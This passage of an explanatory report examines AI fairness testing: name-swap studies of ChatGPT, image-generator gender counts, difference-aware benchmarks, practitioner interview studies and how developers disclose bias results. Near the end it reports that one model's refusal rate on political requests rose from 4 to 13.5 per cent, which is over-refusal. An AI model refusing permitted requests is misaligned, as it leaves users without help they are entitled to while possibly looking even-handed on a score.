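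A more basic problem is that some of CAFFE's paired prompts may warrant different answers. In one pair, the first prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects gay men's lives and the second is about how it affects straight men's. A thoughtful answer about gay men might mention stereotypes that straight men don't face, and CAFFE could mark that difference as a bug. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that some differences are appropriate and leave the final judgement to the tester, but with 75 per cent of pairs failing, a tester would have thousands of judgements to make.

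CAFFE's written record is more useful than its default measure. The recruitment company could set its pass mark by comparing repeated summaries of unchanged CVs, note the assistant's exact version, and ask recruiters to read a sample of the pairs that fail.

### Names in real conversations

Made-up prompts can't show how often a bias appears in ordinary use, but OpenAI had real ChatGPT conversations to study. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) took real requests and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. It used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first response could have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six OpenAI models and millions of conversations.

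A language model then compared the responses and judged whether the difference between them reinforced a harmful stereotype. One request was for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would count as reinforcing a stereotype. Since the same difference could arise by chance, the researchers subtracted the number of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the number that followed it. If 12 pairs in 1,000 followed the stereotype and nine reversed it, the net rate would be 0.3 per cent.

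For gender, the rate was below 0.1 per cent on a random selection of English requests but higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2 per cent when users asked for a story, while every other model stayed below 1 per cent on all tasks. The quality of responses, such as their accuracy or clarity, did not differ significantly by gender or race. Across the models and tasks compared, biases were roughly three to 12 times smaller after the final stage of training, in which developers reward responses that people prefer.

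The results for race are less certain because the language model's judgements matched those of human raters closely on gender stereotypes but less well on racial ones. The model was also used to look for subtler patterns across thousands of conversations, such as simpler language for one group, but people didn't always agree with the differences it reported.

This design is strong because the requests came from real users and the researchers allowed for random variation. But outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. The method changes the user's name but not their writing style or interests, so it can't detect bias triggered by dialect or topic. The study also concerned fairness to the chatbot's user, whereas the CV assistant's user is the recruiter and the person at risk is the applicant, who never sees the conversation. The CV experiments by Nghiem and colleagues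 and by Keita and colleagues are newer and more relevant to that case.

### Counting people in generated images

With images, testers can leave an attribute out of the prompt and see what the model fills in. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team tested an image generator this way. The team wrote prompts about people in everyday situations without specifying gender, generated 50 images from each, and labelled the people by hand. One prompt described a secretary standing and a boss sitting in a conference room. The poses presumably helped the labellers tell the secretary from the boss.

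The paper reproduces four of the images but gives no counts. Suppose the boss was a man in 42 of the 50. The observed share is 84 per cent, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true shares that fits this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.84, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is (0.878 ± 0.109) / 1.077, or about 71 to 92 per cent. The generator clearly produces mostly male bosses for this prompt, but fifty images are too few to detect a smaller tendency. If 30 of the 50 bosses were men, the interval would run from 46 to 72 per cent, which is compatible with an even split. With 300 men in 500 images, it would run from 56 to 64 per cent and rule out an even split.

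Judging whether 84 per cent is fair requires a benchmark, which the interval doesn't provide. Someone who wants equal representation would compare it with 50 per cent, while someone who wants the pictures to match the workforce would need the real proportion. If 75 per cent of bosses in a country were men, the generator might only be reproducing the existing imbalance, since 75 lies inside the interval. If the figure were 60 per cent, the generator would be exaggerating the imbalance. The team has to choose its benchmark before it sees the results, or it can pick whichever makes the product look better.

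Counting only bosses could miss a stereotype, because a generator might draw equal numbers of male and female bosses but give every one of them a female secretary. Testers should therefore also count the gender combinations of boss and secretary. Labelling gender also relies on assumptions, because an invented person has no gender beyond what the viewer infers from hair, clothes and build.

### When answers should differ by group

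Most of these tests treat a difference between groups as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They argue that ignoring these differences can make models both wrong and unfair. In their examples, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse Nazis and suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor, while Anthropic's Claude generated a statement that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

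Some differences between groups are matters of fact or law. The compulsory military draft in the United States has applied to men but not women, and a chatbot that denied this to be even-handed would misinform its users. Bouchard contrasts career advice, which should not depend on a student's gender, with medical advice, where recommended screening may depend on a patient's sex. LangFair therefore omits the counterfactual comparison for such medical advice.

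Other differences depend on values. Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 questions. Four are factual, covering subjects such as US discrimination law and the grounds on which religious groups could seek asylum. The other four require a moral position, for example on which groups deserve extra efforts to increase their numbers in an occupation. In each set, the groups should receive different answers to half the questions and the same answer to the other half.

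Two metrics summarise the results. DiffAware is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware takes all the questions on which the model can earn or lose credit by distinguishing between groups:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

A is the number of times the model correctly distinguishes between groups. B and C count its wrong answers in the first half, where it picks the wrong group or treats the groups alike. D and E count the times it favours one group or the other when it should treat them equally. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right in the first half and wrongly distinguishes between groups 200 times in the second. Its DiffAware is 0.60, and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always distinguished between groups, and always picked the right one when there was one, would score 1.00 on DiffAware but only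 0.50 on CtxtAware.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, which had looked almost perfectly fair on the older tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on either metric. Among the ten models tested in late 2024, more capable ones had higher CtxtAware but not higher DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

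The factual questions are more convincing, because a person who opposes affirmative action would reject the "correct" answers to the questions about occupations, and a model that failed those might only reflect a different political view. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that match their own values instead of averaging all eight. Half of the sets rely on American facts or law, and many questions are rewordings of one another. The legal set, for example, has only 66 separate situations for each half.

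In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation for the low scores. Models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as an easier rule when they have to judge the situation and answer in one step. Their method has the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answer the question. They tested it on the four value-based question sets with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and it gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

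Higher DiffAware doesn't show that the models had learned when to distinguish. In the first step, "different" was the right answer for half the questions, but Llama 3 8B chose it at least 98.9 per cent of the time in every set. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97 per cent of the questions on affirmative action and 11 per cent of those on cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the shortcut had only moved to the first step. They also replaced the models' first-step decisions with the correct ones, and then with the opposite. On two of the four sets, the final answers were about equally good either way, so the first step can't have guided those answers as the method intends.

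A company has to decide for itself when outputs should differ between groups, rather than leave that to a prompt or a similarity score. A recruitment company that uses an assistant to summarise CVs should, for most CVs, expect the same summary whatever the applicant's name. But if a deaf applicant asks for a sign-language interpreter at the interview, the summary should include that request, which a hearing applicant's summary wouldn't contain. If a recruiter asks whether a dress code could exclude an applicant, the answer may rightly depend on whether she wears a baseball cap or a hijab, since US employers must make reasonable allowances for religious practice. The company could mark such cases in its test set beforehand and write down the difference it expects, so that the assistant fails if it gives both applicants the same answer.

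## How development teams use fairness tools and checklists

Someone at the recruitment company needs the knowledge to choose a fairness test, the time to run it and the authority to act on the result. The 161 studies in the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues suggest that practitioners often lack at least one of these.

### Findings from 161 studies

The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies in which researchers had questioned or observed people in industry, and excluded papers that only presented a tool. Interviews were the most common method, appearing in 106 studies with 27 participants on average. Surveys appeared in 28 studies, workshops in 26, and controlled experiments in only two.

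In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought fairness was relevant to their work until a researcher raised it. Those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative, after a chance discovery or an informal chat. Some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful bias. Since 2023, more participants have described established testing procedures, and companies have created specialised roles, including responsible-AI engineer, designer and policy analyst. Many participants in the earlier studies had never used toolkits such as Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. Researchers now meet more people who use them and adapt them to their own products.

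Some of the best evidence that awareness has grown comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners felt that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Most other evidence compares different people in different years, so part of the apparent growth could come from changes in whom researchers recruited.

Resources for responsible AI have not kept up with awareness of it. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Participants described understaffed teams that had to work within deadlines and budgets set by product developers. Start-ups found it harder still, because staff who recognised the need for bias tests were also trying to keep the company in business. More than 120 papers also report that people assigned to responsible AI work lack expertise.

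More than 100 papers found the available guidance too abstract. In one survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, companies struggled to apply published guidelines because the guidelines were not matched to particular stages of development. A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to anyone qualified.

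The counts show how often a complaint appears in research papers, not how many companies have the problem. The samples are mostly Western, and people who volunteer to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues. Deng and colleagues stopped collecting papers in August 2025. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning and few cover generative AI, so they call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems. All nine reviewers had published studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own work.

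### Trying a toolkit for the first time

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), researchers watched practitioners think aloud as they used Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The 11 people who finished the study had come across fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. First, each spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict which pupils would need extra tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools. Then, in an hour-long session, they explored both toolkits, picked one and tried to find and reduce unfairness in their model.

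Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and most of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of those who did so considered whether other details in the records could reveal the same information.

The toolkits also led some participants to change the problem they were solving. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. One said this made Fairlearn's example easier to follow. The change could matter to a school with ten tutoring places, since a yes-or-no prediction that flags 30 pupils doesn't show who is furthest behind.

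Most participants then copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to think through the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive attribute. In an online survey for the same study, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with such problems.

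These results are four years old, and the participants were beginners with about an hour to learn two toolkits, so a trained team would probably do better. Beginners' mistakes still matter because people take the tools seriously. In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), 20 practitioners used fairness toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced their decisions, although the researchers found much to improve in how the tools presented results.

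Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn (one of the reviewers) and others, which found that many practitioners applied every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant or whether it was appropriate. The practitioners then tried to justify the model as fair with the metrics they had picked.

The invented results for the CV assistant show how easily a team could report metrics selectively. Groups A and B had the same error rates but different selection rates. A report that gave only the error rates would be accurate, but customers would not learn that the assistant recommended fewer people from group B. Writing down the metric before the test, as Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires, makes this harder to do.

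### Fairness work inside companies

For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, products or posts a user sees. The interviewees worked at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 spent 10 per cent of their time or less on fairness, while more than half of their time went on building and checking models. Most were neutral about getting more time for fairness. One accepted the balance because work on the "important" metrics had more impact.

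Every company had a specialist fairness team, but these teams typically joined a project only after engineers had released the model for testing with real users. Most participants could choose whether to follow the teams' advice. One participant said engineers would normally remove a single feature if asked, but a fix that needed a lot of work would require "another broader discussion".

Legal teams had a much stronger position. They joined at the start, when engineers needed their approval to use personal data, and participants found their instructions clear, with one describing a refusal as "a clear 'no'". Yan and colleagues emphasise this clarity and early involvement, and recommend that fairness teams work the same way. Authority explains the legal teams' position at least as well, because engineers could not get their data without legal approval but could often go ahead without the fairness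 team's.

The engineers also had to invent many of their own tests. A typical project produced more than five new fairness metrics, even when the team started with metrics from earlier work. About half of the participants had trouble reusing colleagues' metrics because nobody had documented them properly. Others had thousands of groups to compare, while most published metrics assume only a few. The interviews took place in 2022, so they can't show whether practice has improved since 2023. Yan and colleagues spoke only to technical staff, and the fairness teams might have given a different account of why engineers ignored their advice.

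Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry about the constraints businesses put on this work. They identified three: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support. Under these constraints, people aim for a satisfactory evaluation instead of an ideal one, which Smith and colleagues call "satisficing". This can be sensible. With two weeks before a release, the recruitment company might test the largest groups of applicants and schedule the rest for the following month. But it could also call a quick comparison of men and women good enough and never test the other groups. Deng and colleagues report that participants in this research blamed unreasonable deadlines for superficial checks.

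Outside the largest companies, testing may be even less formal. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people on four AI projects at a South American software company in mid-2024. The projects included a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system. Participants checked whether a system worked for different kinds of people, whether it coped with unfamiliar inputs, and whether the training data represented everyone it should. They had few formal guidelines, so they mostly ran a test, looked at the results and adjusted the model. One participant described editing images to change people's shirts, positions and hands.

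Several participants relied on general measures such as accuracy, which reveal unfairness only if the team calculates them separately for each group. One recalled that misleading metrics had given "a false perception that the model was performing well". Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, with little help from the company's professional testers. Participants also complained of poor data, time pressure and a lack of suitable tools and expertise.

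The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes and covered one company. De Souza Santos and colleagues also used GPT-4 Omni to pull relevant quotations from the transcripts, then checked a random fifth of them against the originals. This check could catch invented quotations but not relevant passages the model had missed.

For *Understanding Industry Practitioners’ Experiences in Generative AI Governance*, Do, Babbar and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who develop, check or monitor generative AI systems. One tester said that every project had its own grading scheme, which depended on the model, its use and what the client would accept. Clearly violent or biased responses were easy to judge, but in less clear cases the tester relied on "my own moral compass". Another participant, who worked in financial services, found policies on unequal outcomes vague and thought people had to decide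 how strictly to apply them.

Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but it could easily happen with the CV assistant's summaries unless the company gave its testers written examples of good and bad ones.

### Adapting a fairness checklist

Unlike a toolkit, a checklist doesn't require anyone to write code, but one general enough for any AI system can't specify what a particular team should do. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt a fairness checklist to their own products. The checklist covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring after its launch. In interviews of about an hour, participants edited the checklist while thinking aloud and sketched how their team would use it.

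Teams first had to decide which checklist items to keep, change or remove. Participants working in healthcare, for instance, needed to add rules on patient privacy. One team made such changes at a meeting at the start of each project. Others wanted to rearrange the items by theme because their work did not follow the six stages in order.

The checklist then had to fit into the team's routine. One participant suggested attaching it to the existing privacy review, since colleagues were tired of reviews. That might get more people to complete it, but fairness could become a minor part of a privacy form. Others wanted to add the items to their project-management software. Such software usually closes a task once someone completes it, but a team needs to repeat a fairness check as the system changes.

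The hardest part was turning general questions into tasks with an owner and a deadline. One participant loved an item about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. The table shows how the recruitment company might adapt four other items.

| Checklist item | Possible task for the CV assistant | What the company still has to decide |
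|---|---|---|
| Identify the people affected, including relevant demographic groups | The product manager lists recruiters and applicants, then asks a disability organisation whom the list has left out | Which groups to test first |
| Test with a range of people and compare results by group | A data scientist compares recommendations by sex and age | How large a difference to accept |
| Set up a process for responding to feedback | Support staff send applicants' complaints to the responsible-AI office within two days | Who can correct a recommendation |
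| Monitor fairness after launch | A data scientist repeats the tests whenever the underlying model changes | Who can switch the feature off |

Participants were least certain about the last column. They generally expected a product or project manager to adapt the checklist, but weren't sure who should judge whether a colleague had completed an item properly, or who could stop a release after a bad result. Several wanted an expert to approve the work, but most felt that nobody on their team, or even in their organisation, knew enough.

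Participants said that adapting the checklist could also teach colleagues about fairness and give them a common vocabulary. A data science manager described using an early discussion to explain later that the team had kept race or gender in its data to measure differences between groups. A similar discussion might have prevented the mistake most participants made in the 2022 toolkit study.

The adapted version may not suit the next project, however. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that tailored a form to document one data set, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The form lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second data set.

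Only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before, so many of the others were predicting how their team would behave. The researchers did not measure whether teams that used it released fairer systems. One participant pointed out that the checklist works only for people "engaging in good faith", since a team that just wants approval can tick every box.

### Why practice remains weak

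Practitioners may lack knowledge, lack time and authority, or have tools that don't fit the job. Counting papers can't settle which of these problems matters most. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention missing expertise and more than 120 mention low priority, so at least 81 mention both. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that they lacked time than that they didn't understand the metrics.

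The think-aloud study is the best evidence that knowledge matters. The participants removed sex from the data without being told to by a manager, and they would not have understood why this was a mistake any better with a larger budget. The session was short, but they had prepared at home and could have kept the attribute without any extra work.

The companies that Yan and colleagues studied all employed fairness specialists, so lack of knowledge does not explain the situation there. Most engineers could decline the specialists' advice and had little time to act on it. Hiring more experts would have changed little if they had still arrived late and without the power to insist. At large companies, lack of time and authority is therefore probably the bigger obstacle. A small company may also lack expertise. The recruitment company's two-person office, for example, could have management's full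 support and still choose the wrong metric.

Badly fitted tools cause some problems, since five people in the think-aloud study changed their task to suit the software. But better tools would not remove the need for time and knowledge. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study faced a lot of work to adapt a checklist, even though practitioners had helped design it. A toolkit's developer can explain what each metric measures, but can't know whether a particular employer should worry more about missing qualified applicants or about recommending too few people from one group.

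### Which remedies researchers have tested

Many of the papers in the review recommend training, through university courses, company programmes or mentoring at work, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, fairness testing became "habitual" for some developers, especially where their employer supported them in learning the toolkits. But an employer that pays for training may also allow more time for testing, so the training may not be the only cause. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* cites more direct evidence for datasheets, which are documents that explain how a data set was made and what it contains. Boyd (2021) found that datasheets helped engineers notice and understand ethical problems in training data. Engineers who notice a problem still have to persuade somebody to fix it.

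Researchers have made more progress with tools designed alongside their users. Nineteen of the 161 papers proposed tools or procedures for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Farsight, for example, was developed with ten practitioners and helps people identify possible harms while prototyping with a language model. Another team worked with developers and compliance specialists to create and evaluate an impact assessment template, which was praised for being practical and matching the requirements of the EU AI Act. These studies show that people can use the tools and like them. Deng and colleagues want researchers to study next how such tools work under the ordinary pressures of a company.

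The evidence that customer demand encourages responsible AI work comes from interviews and surveys, not experiments. In two studies in the review, work on explaining models gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it. In the survey that accompanied the think-aloud study, 22 of 24 respondents said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Customer demand might do less to make the CV assistant fair than these findings suggest, because its customers are employers and the people at risk are applicants. Employers worried about lawsuits might ask for bias results, but those with thousands of CVs to read in a few days might care more about speed.

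Some practitioners also argue to their managers that responsible AI protects profits and reputation in the long run. This argument can win them a budget, but several studies warn that companies then do only the work that makes them look good.

Regulation seems to be one of the stronger ways to get a company to start work on responsible AI. Practitioners cite the risk of breaking the law to get money and staff, and some companies have created policies and specialist jobs before a law took effect. European practitioners have been consistently more aware of responsible AI, often because of EU privacy law. These findings are observational, and other differences between countries could explain some of them. They also show more about a company's policies and staff than about the quality of its tests.

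Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but leave its products unchanged. Legal scholars have documented this in American companies' responses to anti-discrimination law. The reviewers recommend rules that require a company to justify its trade-offs and show how it acted on the risks it found. The proposal is reasonable, but they present no trial comparing such rules with ordinary reporting requirements.

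Even less evidence supports changing who makes decisions, although lack of authority is a common complaint. Yan and colleagues recommend bringing fairness teams into projects earlier, which some of their participants wanted, but did not compare projects that did this with projects that did not. Other researchers have proposed review boards modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process.

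A large company could test some of these ideas quite easily. It could pick half of its new projects at random, assign each a fairness specialist from the first month, and give the specialist the power to delay a release. After a year, it could compare what the two sets of teams had tested, how many problems they had fixed and how large the remaining differences between groups were.

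## What companies publish about their tests

The recruitment company has to choose a model to rent before it can test its CV assistant. It could run fairness tests on several models first, but buyers commonly rely on the results that developers publish, partly because reading them takes no computing power. For many models, however, developers publish few results.

### What 186 release reports contained

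In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how much developers disclose about the social effects of their models. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers had published with a new model, including system cards, technical papers and press releases. They also found 248 later sources, mainly peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Of these, 211 contained only third-party results, 17 came from developers testing their own models, and 20 came from developers testing both their own and other companies' models. The study covers general-purpose models, not the products that customers build on them.

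Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each source on seven subjects:

- 0: no evaluation of the subject
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2: a concrete result with little explanation of the method, such as a benchmark score
- 3: enough detail to understand the test and interpret its result

For environmental and financial costs, the volunteers also gave credit for facts such as the type of hardware. When two volunteers scored the same item independently, they gave identical scores 85 per cent of the time.

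The table shows how many release reports scored 0 on each subject. The last column gives the average score of the remaining reports, worked out from the study's quarterly averages.

| Subject | Reports with nothing on it | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 67% | 2.1 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 2.0 |
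| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.6 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.6 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 1.2 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 1.5 |

The main problem with reporting on bias is that two-thirds of the reports left it out. The 61 reports that did cover it had the highest average score of the seven subjects, so developers that publish anything on bias tend to give at least a result.

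The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not how good the test was. A developer could score 3 by fully describing a bias test that was too small to find anything. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that nobody can judge a test until the developer describes it.

### Developers compared with outside testers

On average, first-party evaluations scored 0.77 and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Reuel and colleagues conclude that third parties cover bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers do. They are probably right, but the averages exaggerate the difference. A release report got a 0 for any subject it omitted, whereas the researchers found third-party sources by searching for the subjects, so nearly every source had something to score. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers usually expect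 a description of the method.

Third-party evaluations of bias averaged 2.8 for both Anthropic's and Google's models. All release reports together averaged 0.7 on bias, but those that covered it averaged 2.1.

First-party scores were still lower than third-party scores in a statistical model that controlled for the developer, its country and the type of organisation. Reuel and colleagues write that this held for all seven subjects, but their figures support it for only six. For the seventh, labellers' working conditions, they found no third-party evaluations to compare with the first-party ones.

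Outsiders can't fill that gap with more testing. They can't learn from a model's answers what the company paid the people who labelled its training data, and they can't calculate the energy used in training without the developer's figures. They also concentrate on well-known models, mainly American and then Chinese ones. If the recruitment company rented an obscure model to save money, it might find no bias results from anyone.

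### Why bias reporting declined

The average bias score of release reports fell from 0.94 in 2022 to 0.87 in 2023 and 0.58 in 2024. It was about 0.4 in the first half of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, the last in the data. The third-quarter figure is based on only 11 reports, so the rise may not have lasted.

Part of the decline could come from new developers that never reported much. For example, all three models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 0 on every subject. But some established companies also disclosed less over time. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

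To find out why, they interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models. One, who works at a for-profit company, said bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad.

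Interviewees also gave more practical reasons. They said that most social effects lacked good evaluation methods, that designing new ones took a lot of time, and that they had too few researchers. A university researcher said that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it. Such evaluations do exist, since the study's data include 465 third-party results on bias, but it is fair to doubt that a general bias score can predict how a model will treat job applicants.

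Interviewees also explained that sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to define and because companies already treat toxic output as a threat to their reputation. A chatbot that uses a slur can be in the news the same day, while an assistant that slightly undervalues women's CVs may never produce a single output that makes the bias obvious.

This is weak evidence about companies' motives. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers found all ten through their own contacts and referrals. The interviewers had a question about tests that an employer had run but not reported, but the paper does not include a count of such tests.

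### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The first six rows of the table come from Reuel and colleagues' study and refer to release reports. The last row gives scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test that Anthropic designed, as reported by Fortune (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release reports in the study | 9 | 17 | 15 |
| Bias (0–3) | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
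| Sensitive content (0–3) | 1.33 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Unequal performance (0–3) | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Privacy (0–3) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| Average of all seven subjects (0–3) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Political even-handedness, November 2025 | 94% | 89% | 97% |

Google had the highest overall average of any developer in the study, but it was less than half the maximum. The averages cover several years of releases and stop in 2025, so they describe each company's habits better than its current practice. They can also miss good work that a company publishes elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's study of how ChatGPT responds to users with different names drew on millions of real conversations but appeared as a separate paper, so a buyer who read only the system cards might never see it.

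The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators, is less useful for this comparison. According to Reuel and colleagues, it covered 14 models and recorded risk evaluations only in general terms, such as whether a developer had tested for unintentional harm. Earlier work, including Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024, suggested that developers' reporting on bias and privacy was fragmented.

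In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat opposing political views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". It built an automated test that compares a model's responses to matched requests from opposing political sides, and ran it on six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, graded the responses.

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4, which had scored only 66 per cent in the main test. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on the grader. But Anthropic's test ranked Claude below models from Google and xAI, so the grader wasn't simply biased towards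 its maker's models.

A later result came with less explanation. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that three newer Claude models had scored 99 per cent for even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that the pages it checked didn't give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site, so it is a weak source, and the details may exist on a page it didn't check. If they don't, readers can't interpret the score. A score of 99 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 95 to 99.8 per cent if the test used 100 pairs, or about 98.2 to 99.5 per cent if it used 1,000.

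The site also ran its own test, in which a judge from another developer rated two Claude models as even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This result neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's figure, because the two tests had different designs, as the site acknowledges, and because even a model that passed all 36 pairs could be uneven on up to 8 per cent of similar pairs.

A single score can also hide a change in behaviour. *Section 8*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, lists results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The model scored 94.5 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 97.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It mentioned opposing views in 47 per cent of responses, up from 44 per cent, but it also refused 13.5 per cent of requests, up from 4 per cent. It makes sense to publish the refusal rate alongside the score, because a model that refused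 both sides equally could look perfectly even-handed and be useless.

### Bias in a 200-page system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has more than 200 pages. About seven cover bias and integrity, using three tests: political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark on stereotypes. Another of Anthropic's 2026 cards uses the same three headings, which should make it easier to follow results from one model to the next.

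BBQ is the only one of the three designed around protected attributes. According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview correctly answered every question for which the text gave too little information, with a bias score of 0.01 per cent. A later model can hardly improve on that, so BBQ will show a large increase in Claude's bias but not a further reduction.

The chapter on capabilities also reports results in many languages, which could show whether the model serves some speakers worse than others. But none of the three bias headings refers to decisions about people, such as which applicants should get an interview. The recruitment company could read all seven pages without learning whether the model writes different summaries for men and women.

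Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The card's table of contents lists outside testing under automated AI research, cybersecurity safeguards and hidden instructions, but not under bias. Anthropic uses outside evaluators as part of its framework for complying with Californian and European rules on advanced AI, and it draws on their findings when assessing "systemic risk areas". This is consistent with the interviewee's remark that companies run tests when the law requires them.

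Commercial pressure may also explain why political bias gets so much attention. Fortune linked Anthropic's 2025 test to the Trump administration's new purchasing rules and to complaints about political bias, which could damage an AI company's business. Political even-handedness matters, but even a score of 99 per cent on it doesn't show how a model treats older or disabled people.

### OpenAI's choice of words

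In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words connected with ethics and safety in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared in his previous job title at Uber.

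In 2024, the articles contained 687 uses of "safe" and related words, 386 of "risk" and seven of "ethics". OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, where it appeared in 31 of 180.

Wilfley and colleagues connect these results to "ethics-washing", in which a company talks about ethics to protect its reputation without accepting any real constraint. The term does not fit OpenAI well, because the company hardly talks about ethics. OpenAI is better described as presenting its responsibilities mainly as technical problems of safety and risk, which leaves less room for questions about who benefits and who loses.

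Word counts are useful for showing which subjects a company wants the public to associate with it, but they can't show what it tests. A team could run a thorough bias study and call it work on fairness or safety, and OpenAI did publish a large fairness study during this period.

### Three reasons a result may be missing

When the recruitment company finds no bias result for a model, the developer may not have run a test, or it may have run one and kept the result private. Outsiders can't tell which, and Reuel and colleagues score both cases 0 in their study. A developer that hadn't tested for bias could easily clear this up by saying so, but they looked for such statements while compiling their data and found none.

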